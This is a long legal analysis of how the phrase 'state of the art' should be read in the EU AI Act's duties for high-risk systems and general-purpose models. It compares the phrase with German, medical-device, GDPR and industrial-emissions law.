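# The meaning of "state of the art" in the EU AI Act's obligations

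## Where does the AI Act use the phrase "state of the art"?

Several of the duties that the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places on providers refer to the "state of the art". A provider is the person or company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In everyday English, "state of the art" means the most advanced stage a technique has reached. Lawyers often use it for something more modest, and the Act does not settle which meaning applies. Because a test in this field can go out of date within months, the two meanings may lead to quite different duties.

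### Two regimes and their supervisors

The Act regulates finished applications, which it calls AI systems, separately from the general-purpose models on which many applications run.

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists the uses, including hiring, education, credit, biometrics and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system that is a safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules.

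A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. Article 53 requires all providers of such models to document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

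The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, extended the Office's remit to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A company that trains a general-purpose model and sells a recruitment tool based on it therefore answers to the AI Office for both.

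Neither regime prescribes technical methods in detail, leaving that to standards and codes. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A code of practice has less force because it gives no such presumption, as the EU's legislators confirmed in recital 41 of the Omnibus. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers of general-purpose models may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Those who follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The current code is the General-Purpose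 AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which has its own definition of "state of the art".

### The occurrences

Eight provisions in the articles of the Act contain the phrase "state of the art". The wording below is from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Eduverse's collection on education law covers high-risk systems in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, general-purpose models in *General-purpose AI models*, and the marking of AI-generated content in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Articles 4a and 25(4) are in the Omnibus. The sentence quoted from Article 96(1) dates from the 2024 Act, and the Omnibus changed only other parts of that paragraph.

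| Provision | Exact words | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 4a(1)(b), formerly Art. 10(5)(b) | "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, including pseudonymisation" | Anyone who processes sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI under this article | 27 July 2026 |
| Art. 8(1) | "taking into account … the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI ..." | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
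| Art. 25(4) | "other assistance based on the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | As for Art. 8(1) |
| Art. 50(2) | "taking into account … the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
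| Art. 51(3) | "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" | The Commission, when it updates the thresholds for systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Art. 53(1)(c) | "including through state-of-the-art technologies" | Providers of general-purpose models, who must respect copyright holders' opt-outs | 2 August 2025 |
| Art. 55(1)(a) | "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
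| Art. 96(1), last subparagraph | "shall take due account of the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI" | The Commission, when it writes guidelines on how to apply the Act | 2 August 2026 |

The phrase also appears throughout the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recitals are not legally binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The Council of the European Union's text of the 2024 Act includes them in full, and the Omnibus has its own recitals.

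| Recital | Words | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | "take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI" | Requirements for high-risk systems (Art. 8) |
| 65 | "in light of the state of the art in AI" | Choice of risk-management measures (Art. 9) |
| 74 | "in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) |
| 88 | "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Help from suppliers (Art. 25) |
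| 111 | "the state of the art at the time of entry into force" | Training computation as a measure of capability (Art. 51) |
| 116 | "reflect the state of the art" | Content of codes of practice (Art. 56) |
| 121 | "in line with the state of the art" | Role of standards (Art. 40) |
| 133 | "as reflected in the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Marking of AI-generated content (Art. 50) |
| 12 of the Omnibus | "align with the state-of-the-art measures" | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes (Art. 5) |

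Some recitals use the phrase where the articles they explain do not. Article 9, on risk management, does not contain it and instead uses "appropriate", "acceptable" and "technically feasible". Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, while recital 74 describes a level "in accordance with" the state of the art. A recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks, so for both articles the duty to take the state of the art into account comes from Article 8(1), which governs the whole set of requirements.

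### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Omnibus did not change the phrase in Articles 8(1), 50(2), 51(3), 53(1)(c), 55(1)(a) and 96(1). Its effects on the other two provisions are easy to overlook.

Article 10(5) used to let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. "State-of-the-art" security was one of the conditions. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and added Article 4a, which keeps the condition in the same words but extends both the permission and the condition to deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) and to providers of other AI systems and models.

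Article 25(4) concerns the written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components. The restated paragraph keeps the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a new entry in Article 99(4) makes breaching the paragraph punishable by a fine.

The new Recital 12 of the Omnibus accompanies a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not meant to produce such material but foreseeably could, the provider avoids the ban only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include data cleaning, refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain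 requests), filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. Of the passages in the two tables, this one comes closest to explaining what state-of-the-art protection against a harmful model output would consist of. But it concerns one narrow prohibition, and Article 5 itself does not use the phrase.

The Omnibus's largest effect was to delay the high-risk requirements. The date for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the law firm Cooley). The legislators' main reason, set out in recitals 2 and 40, was that the harmonised standards and the national authorities were late. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities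 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without anyone measuring it against the state of the art under Article 8.

The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the AI Office can already enforce Article 55(1)(a) against the developers of the most capable models, but no authority has yet had occasion to apply Article 8(1).

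### No definition, and several wordings

Article 3 defines the Act's terms, but it does not define "state of the art". AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the 2024 articles in a database of AI laws, shows that the list includes "risk", "deep fake", "harmonised standard", "subject" and three kinds of data set. The Omnibus did not add a definition of "state of the art" either. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus reworded "safety component" and added definitions for two sizes of company.

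The closest term defined in Article 3 is "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. That definition concerns how powerful a model is, so it doesn't help in deciding whether a test or a safeguard is up to date. The European Commission adds to the ambiguity by using "state-of-the-art" to mean the most advanced models in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. Article 51(3), on the thresholds for systemic risk, fits that sense. But in Article 55(1)(a) the phrase describes the protocols and tools for evaluating a model, which may lag well behind the model itself.

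"Generally acknowledged" appears in Articles 8(1), 25(4), 50(2) and 96(1), but not in the chapter on general-purpose models. On a natural reading, the phrase makes the standard less demanding, or at least slower to change, because a technique must be accepted by people other than its inventors before providers have to take it into account. A method that one laboratory developed recently could be the state of the art without being generally acknowledged. *Article 8*, the European Commission's plain-language summary, instead says that providers must take into account "the latest developments in AI technology", which is close to the opposite of what is generally acknowledged. The summary carries a notice that it has no legal force.

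The provisions also use different verbs. A provider who must take the state of the art into account has to consider it, but may decide against following it for good reasons. Article 8(1) lists it alongside the system's intended purpose, and Article 50(2) lists it alongside the cost of marking and the limits of each type of content. Article 55(1)(a) lists no other considerations and requires protocols and tools to reflect the state of the art, so a provider who studied current methods and then ran an outdated test would not have complied. The protocols must also be "standardised", though, and standardisation takes time. Article 50(2) is the only one of the eight provisions that indicates where to look for the state of the art, which "may be reflected in relevant technical standards".

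These differences in wording should not be given too much weight. The Act has 24 official language versions, all equally authentic, so a court would not decide a case on the English wording alone. The legislators also added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and "generally acknowledged" may be missing there partly because those rules were drafted separately. Still, the phrase appears in the main duty for high-risk systems but not in Article 55's evaluation duty for the most capable models, so a provider who wanted to read it into Article 55 would have to explain its absence.

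### Alignment in the text

Alignment (making a model's behaviour and aims match human intent or values) has a small place in the Act. Recital 110, which gives examples of systemic risk, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the concerns that international approaches have identified. The list also includes deliberate misuse, easier access to chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The European Commission's questions and answers paraphrase the alignment concern as "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models", omitting the word "alignment".

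The word "alignment" also appears in Annex XI, on technical documentation, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe, where applicable, their adversarial testing and their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Unlike a recital, an annex is binding, but this one only requires a description. No article directly obliges a provider to align a model, by state-of-the-art means or any other. However, if a misaligned model could escape human control on a scale that amounts to a systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) requires its provider to assess and mitigate that risk. The phrase "state of the art" appears in point (a) of that paragraph, on evaluation, but not in point (b).

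## What did "state of the art" mean in earlier European law?

European legislators used "state of the art" for decades before the AI Act, mostly in laws on the environment and technical products, but seldom defined it. Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022), in *SMART*, found no binding definition in EU law on cybersecurity or data protection. Each field has its own working meaning, and some meanings require much more of a company than others.

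### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

The best-known attempt to put such phrases in order comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The appeal court thought parliament should have set a more concrete standard, and referred the question to the German Federal Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), and compared three formulas while explaining why a law may use such open wording.

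The least demanding formula is "generally accepted rules of technology" (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*). To apply it, an authority or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think. The technique must have proved itself in practice, as Kumari and colleagues explain, but it need not be the best available. The judges objected that this formula lags behind technical development.

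A law can avoid the lag by referring to the "state of the art", in German *Stand der Technik*. A technique then doesn't need to be generally recognised or confirmed in practice. But this makes the work of officials and judges harder, because they can no longer rely on what most technicians think and have to establish and assess the technical facts themselves.

The Atomic Energy Act set a still stricter standard, the "state of science and technology" (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*), under which the latest scientific findings count even if nobody can yet put them into practice. (EU product liability law has a similar phrase, which the Court of Justice has limited to accessible knowledge.) Heselhaus (2023), in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment agency, points out that a very dangerous activity may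 therefore have to wait until someone invents the missing safeguard. Heselhaus found the same three levels in EU, German, Austrian and Swiss law. At the two lower levels, regulators in all four systems also consider a measure's cost.

It is less clear how much practical testing *Stand der Technik* requires. The Constitutional Court required none. Germany's emission control statute defines the term by advanced processes that appear suitable in practice, and gives special weight to comparable processes that have already worked in operation. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, a note on workplace safety, the technique must have succeeded in practice, and the level is determined by comparing the solutions that firms already use. The Architektenkammer NRW's *Bedeutung von technischen Regelwerken* (2026), guidance from a German chamber of architects,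 describes a technique whose effectiveness can be demonstrated but which has not yet proved itself over the long term. Together, these definitions suggest that a technique needs some evidence from real use, but not a long record.

German law does not follow the scale strictly. The DVGW, Germany's technical association for gas and water, cites a count of about forty different such formulas in German legislation. In construction, the two lower levels have largely merged. Halstenberg (2025), in *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen*, observes that courts often treat any current technical rulebook as a set of generally accepted rules, so builders in effect work to the *Stand der Technik*.

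The Kalkar judges also explained why a legislator might prefer an open formula. They thought rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of the public, whereas an open reference keeps protection up to date without a new law. They acknowledged that Parliament then leaves a "regulatory deficit", which administrators and courts have to fill case by case. They also said that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be.

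### Article 8 in German and French

The German version of Article 8(1) of the AI Act refers to the "allgemein anerkannten Stand der Technik". The adjective comes from the lowest level of the scale and the noun from the middle one. Under the Kalkar definitions, this is close to a contradiction, because *Stand der Technik* does not require general recognition.

*Grundsätze für die Auslegung der Anforderungen an KI-Systeme mit hohem Risiko* (Caballero Cuevas, 2025), a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, gives more weight to the adjective. Its reading draws on a definition in a draft Commission request to the standards bodies. On this reading, the phrase covers the widespread and recognised rules of technology in AI, but not research results that are still experimental or not yet mature enough. This standard is nearly the same as the lowest Kalkar level.

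The German wording may not be such strong evidence, though. The same combination appears in the German text of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, and Heselhaus is wary of reading national categories into it. Other legal languages do not always share the German system, and the EU courts give EU terms a meaning of their own. Heselhaus thinks the regulation's many variants of "state of the art" do not necessarily refer to different levels, except for "state of science and technology".

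The French versions support this caution. Article 8(1) of the AI Act has "l'état de la technique généralement reconnu" in French, which matches the English and the German. But in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the English has "state of the art" and the German has *Stand der Technik*, while the French has "l'état des connaissances", the state of knowledge. To a German lawyer, that phrase would suggest the level required for nuclear reactors. The people who settled the wording of these laws evidently did not use a common scale.

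### Medical devices: accepted good practice

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 has the wording closest to the AI Act's. Its Annex I, which sets out the general safety requirements, contains the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" twice, once about whether a device's remaining risks are acceptable and once about the manufacturer's measures to control risk.

Heselhaus finds it surprising at first sight that the regulation requires only the generally acknowledged state of the art for patient safety, since a widely accepted technique is usually not a recent one. Heselhaus's explanation is that the annex also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. Elsewhere, the German text of the regulation uses plain *Stand der Technik* for software development, the "newest" state of the art for updating a clinical evaluation plan, and the state of science and technology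 for the design of clinical investigations, where patients are directly exposed. Heselhaus concludes that there is no single state of the art even within one law, because each provision sets its own according to what it is meant to protect.

The regulation does not define the term, although the consultancy Oriel STAT A MATRIX counted twelve uses of it there and twenty in the companion regulation on diagnostic tests. Manufacturers therefore turn to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), was the first to define the term, as a stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, explains that this is closer to generally accepted good practice in technology and medicine, not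 the state of science. Rimsys, which sells compliance software, tells manufacturers that the term does not necessarily mean the most advanced technical features.

In this field the state of the art is also used to judge results. A company's top management sets a policy on acceptable risk. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, guidance from the British standards body, the policy takes account of regulations, standards, stakeholders' concerns and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The manufacturer then judges the device's remaining risk against criteria based on that policy, and may review data and literature on similar products as part of this. A new infusion pump that harmed patients noticeably more often than its competitors would presumably fail this comparison, even if its parts were conventional.

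The main dispute has been over cost. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), the European Commission objected in 2010 to passages in ISO 14971 that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. The 2012 European edition therefore required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. The bodies that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep the economics in a separate document. Assessors now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible, so in practice manufacturers can stop there.

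### Data protection: the most effective measure on the market

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, to build data protection into their processing. Article 32 requires security measures. Both list the state of the art among the factors to take into account, along with the cost of implementation, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risk to people's rights.

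The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained the phrase in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Under the guidelines, controllers must keep track of current technical progress "that is available in the market". A footnote cites the Kalkar decision as a possible basis for an objective definition. It places the state of the art between scientific knowledge and generally accepted rules, and identifies it with the technology that "exists in the market and is most effective in achieving the objectives identified". This is a higher standard than accepted good practice, because the most effective product on the market may have few users and be unknown to most practitioners.

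The standard also changes while the processing continues. A measure that was once adequate can become inadequate, so a controller who fails to keep up may breach Article 25 without having changed anything. Kumari and colleagues point out that this is a problem for certificates, because a certification body does not have to monitor continuously whether the certified company is keeping up. The EDPB also applies the criterion to organisational measures, such as staff training and internal policies, on the ground that poor organisation can undermine good technology.

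Because of the other factors, organisations do not have to buy the best of everything. The state of the art is the same for a hospital and a tennis club, but their processing carries different risks, so they may need different measures. Cost, which the EDPB interprets to include time and staff, can justify choosing a less costly measure if it is also effective, but not processing data in breach of the GDPR's principles.

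### Industrial emissions: an official list

EU law on industrial pollution uses a related term, "best available techniques", and, unlike the laws discussed so far, defines its term. In the 2010 wording of the Industrial Emissions Directive, which Kumari and colleagues reproduce, "best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" techniques are those developed on a scale that allows the industry concerned to use them under economically and technically viable conditions. A technique can count as available even if nobody in the operator's country uses it, as long as the operator has reasonable access to it. Legal scholars in Germany treat best available techniques as the minimum content of *Stand der Technik*.

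On its own, the definition would leave permit authorities with the same problem of proof that the Kalkar judges described, so the EU added a procedure. Member states, industry and environmental groups periodically review the techniques for each industrial sector in the Seville process, named after the city where the Commission's coordinating office is. The results go into long reference documents and shorter "conclusions", which set emission levels for the techniques. Heselhaus describes the conclusions as a snapshot of a moving target that also works as a binding minimum. Authorities may set stricter limits, and in individual cases they may depart from the conclusions after weighing the circumstances.

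A 1984 EU directive referred to the best available technology "not entailing excessive costs", a compromise between strict German emission rules and the laxer British practice of deciding plant by plant. At first the EU largely followed the British model, with extensive guidance and few binding limits. Over the following decades it made the guidance steadily more binding, which Heselhaus considers politically ingenious.

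### One safeguard under six meanings

Suppose two sound, published studies have shown that a new safeguard prevents a serious failure, and one firm uses it in its products. Does a competitor already have to adopt the safeguard?

| Meaning | What decides the question | Required already? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners think | No |
| *Stand der Technik* | Whether it demonstrably works in operation, at a bearable cost | Probably |
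| State of science and technology | The latest scientific findings | Yes, even before the first firm used it |
| Medical devices, as ISO 14971 defines the term | Accepted good practice | Probably not |
| GDPR | What the market offers, weighed with cost and risk | If the competitor can obtain it and the risk justifies the cost |
| Best available techniques | Whether the sector could use it, and what the official conclusions contain | Not as a binding minimum until the conclusions include it |

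If the level of *Stand der Technik* comes from comparing existing solutions, a single firm can set it by having the best one, and a competitor cannot defend itself by pointing to what other firms usually do. The competitor could still argue that its product is too different for the comparison, or that the cost is out of proportion.

Under the GDPR, other controllers have to consider the first firm's safeguard if the firm sells it, or if the studies contain enough detail for a supplier to offer a version. If the firm keeps the working version to itself, it is hard to call the safeguard available in the market.

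The device maker's "probably not" is the least certain entry in the table. Any competent literature review would find the two published studies, and the manufacturer has to reduce risk as far as possible. It would therefore have to justify leaving out a measure that demonstrably works, even if the measure is not yet accepted practice. Once the first firm's devices have a visibly better safety record, the benchmark for acceptable risk may become stricter for all the others.

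### Which meaning fits Article 8?

Both the wording and the design of Article 8 suggest that "state of the art" has the meaning it has in medical device law. Article 8 uses the same phrase as Annex I of the Medical Devices Regulation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino showed that the Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9, on risk management, closely followed the device rules. In that draft, the phrase appeared in Article 9 itself, next to a reference to harmonised standards. The Act also relies on conformity assessment against such standards, as EU product-safety law generally does. Some AI systems, such as diagnostic software, can also be medical devices, and their manufacturers then have to satisfy both laws. It would be odd if the same words meant accepted good practice in one law and the best product on the market in the other. If this is right, a provider of a high-risk system has to know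 and consider what competent practitioners in the field already accept, but usually need not adopt the safeguard in the example until others have done so.

The ISO 14971 definition, however, is weak evidence of what the EU meant by "state of the art" in 2017, because it comes from a standards body rather than a legislator and appeared two years after the Medical Devices Regulation. The device rules also combine the phrase with a duty to reduce risk as far as possible. Article 9 of the AI Act has a counterpart in the words "technically feasible", and many measures are technically feasible before they are generally accepted. A strict authority could therefore treat accepted practice as only the minimum required of a provider. Fraser and Bello y Villarino instead expected assessors of AI systems to take state-of-the-art measures as sufficient evidence, as they do for devices.

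Another objection concerns the law's purpose. If Heselhaus is right that each provision has its own state of the art, depending on what it protects, the match in wording with the device rules is weaker evidence of a shared meaning than it seems. The requirements for high-risk systems protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and many of the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, involve personal data. The organisations that use these systems already have to keep up with the market under the GDPR. However, Article 8 includes the words "generally acknowledged", which the GDPR lacks, and a court would need a good reason to disregard them.

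The most practical difficulty is that accepted good practice has to exist before anyone can take it into account. Medical device makers can draw on similar products and long clinical experience. Some AI techniques have no comparable record, so "generally acknowledged" could refer to nothing, or to whatever most firms do. Caballero Cuevas favours the reading based on recognised rules, but also wants the requirements to evolve with the technology. To make Article 8 require something in so new a field, a court would have to assess the techniques itself, as the Kalkar judges described for *Stand der Technik*.

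## What does the phrase require of a high-risk AI system?

"Generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 8(1) most plausibly means accepted good practice. This leaves open whether accepted practice is the most an authority may demand of a provider, the least it must demand, or one consideration among several. The answer depends on how Article 8(1) interacts with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, especially Article 9 on risk management.

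### How Article 8(1) works

Article 8(1), in the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, requires high-risk systems to comply with Articles 9 to 15. The state of the art, like the system's intended purpose, is something to take into account in doing so, so falling behind it is not a breach in itself. An authority would have to find a breach of one of those articles, and would use the state of the art to decide how much that article requires. Caballero Cuevas accordingly treats Article 8 as a set of principles for interpreting the other requirements.

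Many of those requirements are matters of degree, so there is plenty to interpret.

| Requirement | Words that leave the level open | What current practice could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (Art. 10(3)) | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | How thoroughly a provider should clean and check data |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13(1)) | "sufficiently transparent" | Which explanations of an output a provider can offer |
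| Human oversight (Art. 14(1)) | "effectively overseen" | Which interfaces help people to notice mistakes |
| Accuracy and robustness (Art. 15(1)) | "appropriate level" | Which error rates comparable systems achieve |
| Errors and faults (Art. 15(4)) | "as resilient as possible" | Which backup and fail-safe designs work |
| Cybersecurity (Art. 15(5)) | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Which defences stop known attacks |

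Other requirements do not change with technical progress. The logs of a remote biometric identification system must record when each use began and ended. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

Under the second sentence of Article 8(1), providers must take the Article 9 risk management system into account when they meet the other requirements. If the risk assessment shows that manipulated inputs could do serious harm, the system needs stronger defences under Article 15 than one where manipulation would have little effect.

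### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life. The provider must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, update this assessment with what it learns after the system is on sale, and adopt measures against the risks. Article 9(5) contains two tests.

One test concerns the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the provider has applied its safeguards. This risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The other test concerns the choice of measures. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development and, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also inform the organisations that use the system and, where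 appropriate, train them.

Article 9(5) does not specify who decides whether a system's residual risk is acceptable, or by what criterion. In practice the provider decides first, because the makers of hiring tools and most other Annex III systems assess their own conformity. A market surveillance authority may later disagree. Article 9(8) limits the provider's discretion somewhat by requiring tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so the provider cannot choose a threshold to fit the results.

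Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. Taken literally, this would exempt the worst case, a danger that nobody can do anything about. The exemption is probably narrow, because Article 9(5) provides for risks "that cannot be eliminated", and a provider can nearly always reduce a risk somewhat or at least warn about it.

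### The definition in the standardisation request

The Act does not define "state of the art", but the Commission does in its instructions to CEN and Cenelec, the European bodies writing the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The Commission adopted its first request for these standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025.

An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) currently defines the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time" in products, processes and services, based on "the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and ..." and "accepted as good practice in technology". The annex adds that the state of the art "does not necessarily imply" the latest scientific research if that research is still experimental or not mature enough. The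 first part of the definition closely follows the medical device standard, ISO 14971.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), which preceded the first request, has almost the same definition in a footnote. The draft required the standards to "reflect" the state of the art, whereas the 2025 annex requires them to take it into account. The difference matters little, because a recital of the 2025 decision still uses "reflect".

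The definition excludes experimental research less firmly than Caballero Cuevas's reading suggests. The words "does not necessarily imply" do not rule such research out altogether, and a method's maturity and acceptance matter under the definition, not its age. A method published six months ago could qualify if it had held up in large tests and the field had adopted it, which can happen quickly in AI.

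The definition also has limited legal force. The Commission addressed its decision to the two standards bodies, and a court interpreting Article 8(1) would not have to follow it. The definition is still the best evidence of the Commission's view, since the decision cites the phrase in Article 8 as the reason the standards must reflect the state of the art.

### Ceiling, floor or yardstick?

If authorities could never ask a provider for more than accepted practice, a provider who had installed the usual safeguards would comply however much risk remained, and the test of acceptable residual risk would have no effect. The words "technically feasible" also extend beyond accepted practice. In favour of such a limit, the definition excludes immature research, and the words "generally acknowledged" support the same reading. Providers would also know when they had done enough.

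These objections do not refute all of the ceiling reading. Article 8(1) also applies to Article 9, so an authority would find it hard to fault a provider simply for not using an experimental technique.

If accepted practice is instead a minimum, every provider must at least keep up with it. Recital 65 supports this reading, because it calls for the "most appropriate" measures in light of the state of the art and for regular review. Article 17(2) lets small firms run a simpler quality management system, but they must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

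This minimum is flexible, however, because the provider only has to take accepted practice into account. Under recital 65, it should document and explain the choices it makes. Article 17(1)(e) similarly allows providers to comply by means other than the harmonised standards. A provider may therefore leave out a common defence if it has considered that defence and uses another that protects just as well.

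Practice may also advance after a system is on the market. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform to the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act does not settle whether a system can stop conforming merely because the field has advanced. Recalling products after every improvement would be unworkable, but a provider would find it hard to argue that its system still conformed if it knew that attackers routinely got past its defence and that its competitors had all replaced theirs.

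The yardstick reading separates the question of whether the provider did what competent practitioners do from the question of whether the residual risk is acceptable. The state of the art measures the provider's effort and can inform the judgement about residual risk, but meeting it does not make an unacceptable residual risk acceptable. The structure of Article 9(5) supports this, because the article makes acceptable residual risk a separate requirement and contains no exception for providers who used the best accepted measures. In a loose parallel, matching the state of the art is also not enough under Recital 12 of the European Union's AI Omnibus, which concerns sexual deepfakes.

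One could reply that Article 8(1) also governs the acceptability test. Like a maker of medical devices, an AI provider could then argue that its risk is acceptable because no competing system is safer. On that argument, any weakness shared by the whole industry would be acceptable. But an authority could also consider how people do the same task without AI, and the rights of those affected, which do not depend on what the provider's competitors have achieved.

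The yardstick reading fits the text best because it gives effect to both tests in Article 9(5). It is also hard on providers, since a firm can follow every accepted practice and still be unable to sell its system, and it may not know the limit in advance.

### Where should risk reduction stop?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in 2023 that the state of the art gives no principled answer to this question. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and about the definition in the 2022 draft request. They called the phrase's meaning so vague as to be circular. They could not tell whether standards had to match an existing state of the art or determined what it was.

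In the draft Act, the state of the art included what harmonised standards reflected, while the Commission was telling the standards bodies to reflect the state of the art. The final Act removed part of this circularity, as Article 8(1) no longer mentions standards. The problem remains in practice, because a provider who follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, and few authorities will look for a different state of the art in a field that a standard covers.

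Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suspected that the phrase meant little more than current good practice in industry. They quoted the definition without its clause on accepted good practice, but that clause supports their suspicion. They worried that industry practice depends partly on commercial pressure, and cited a report from January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in AI products and speed up its reviews to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. If smaller firms copy the large ones, competition can lower accepted practice and any legal standard tied to it.

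Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed reasonableness as an alternative, as courts apply it in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how far it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Lower speed limits, for example, prevent accidents but make cars less useful. They suggested the British safety standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rather than giving cost and risk equal weight. Under ALARP, a firm may omit a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Because acceptable risk is partly a political question, they wanted regulators and affected groups to have a say in what counts as acceptable.

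The legislators adopted some of the amendments the two authors had discussed. "Technically feasible" came from the European Parliament, and the restriction to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate came from the Council. Article 9(4) also refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. But the final article omits the Parliament's proposals that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable and that measures be weighed against a system's benefits. The Parliament's reference to experts and outside stakeholders appears only in recital 65. A provider who considers a safeguard too expensive therefore has some support in Article 9, but no express right to rely on cost.

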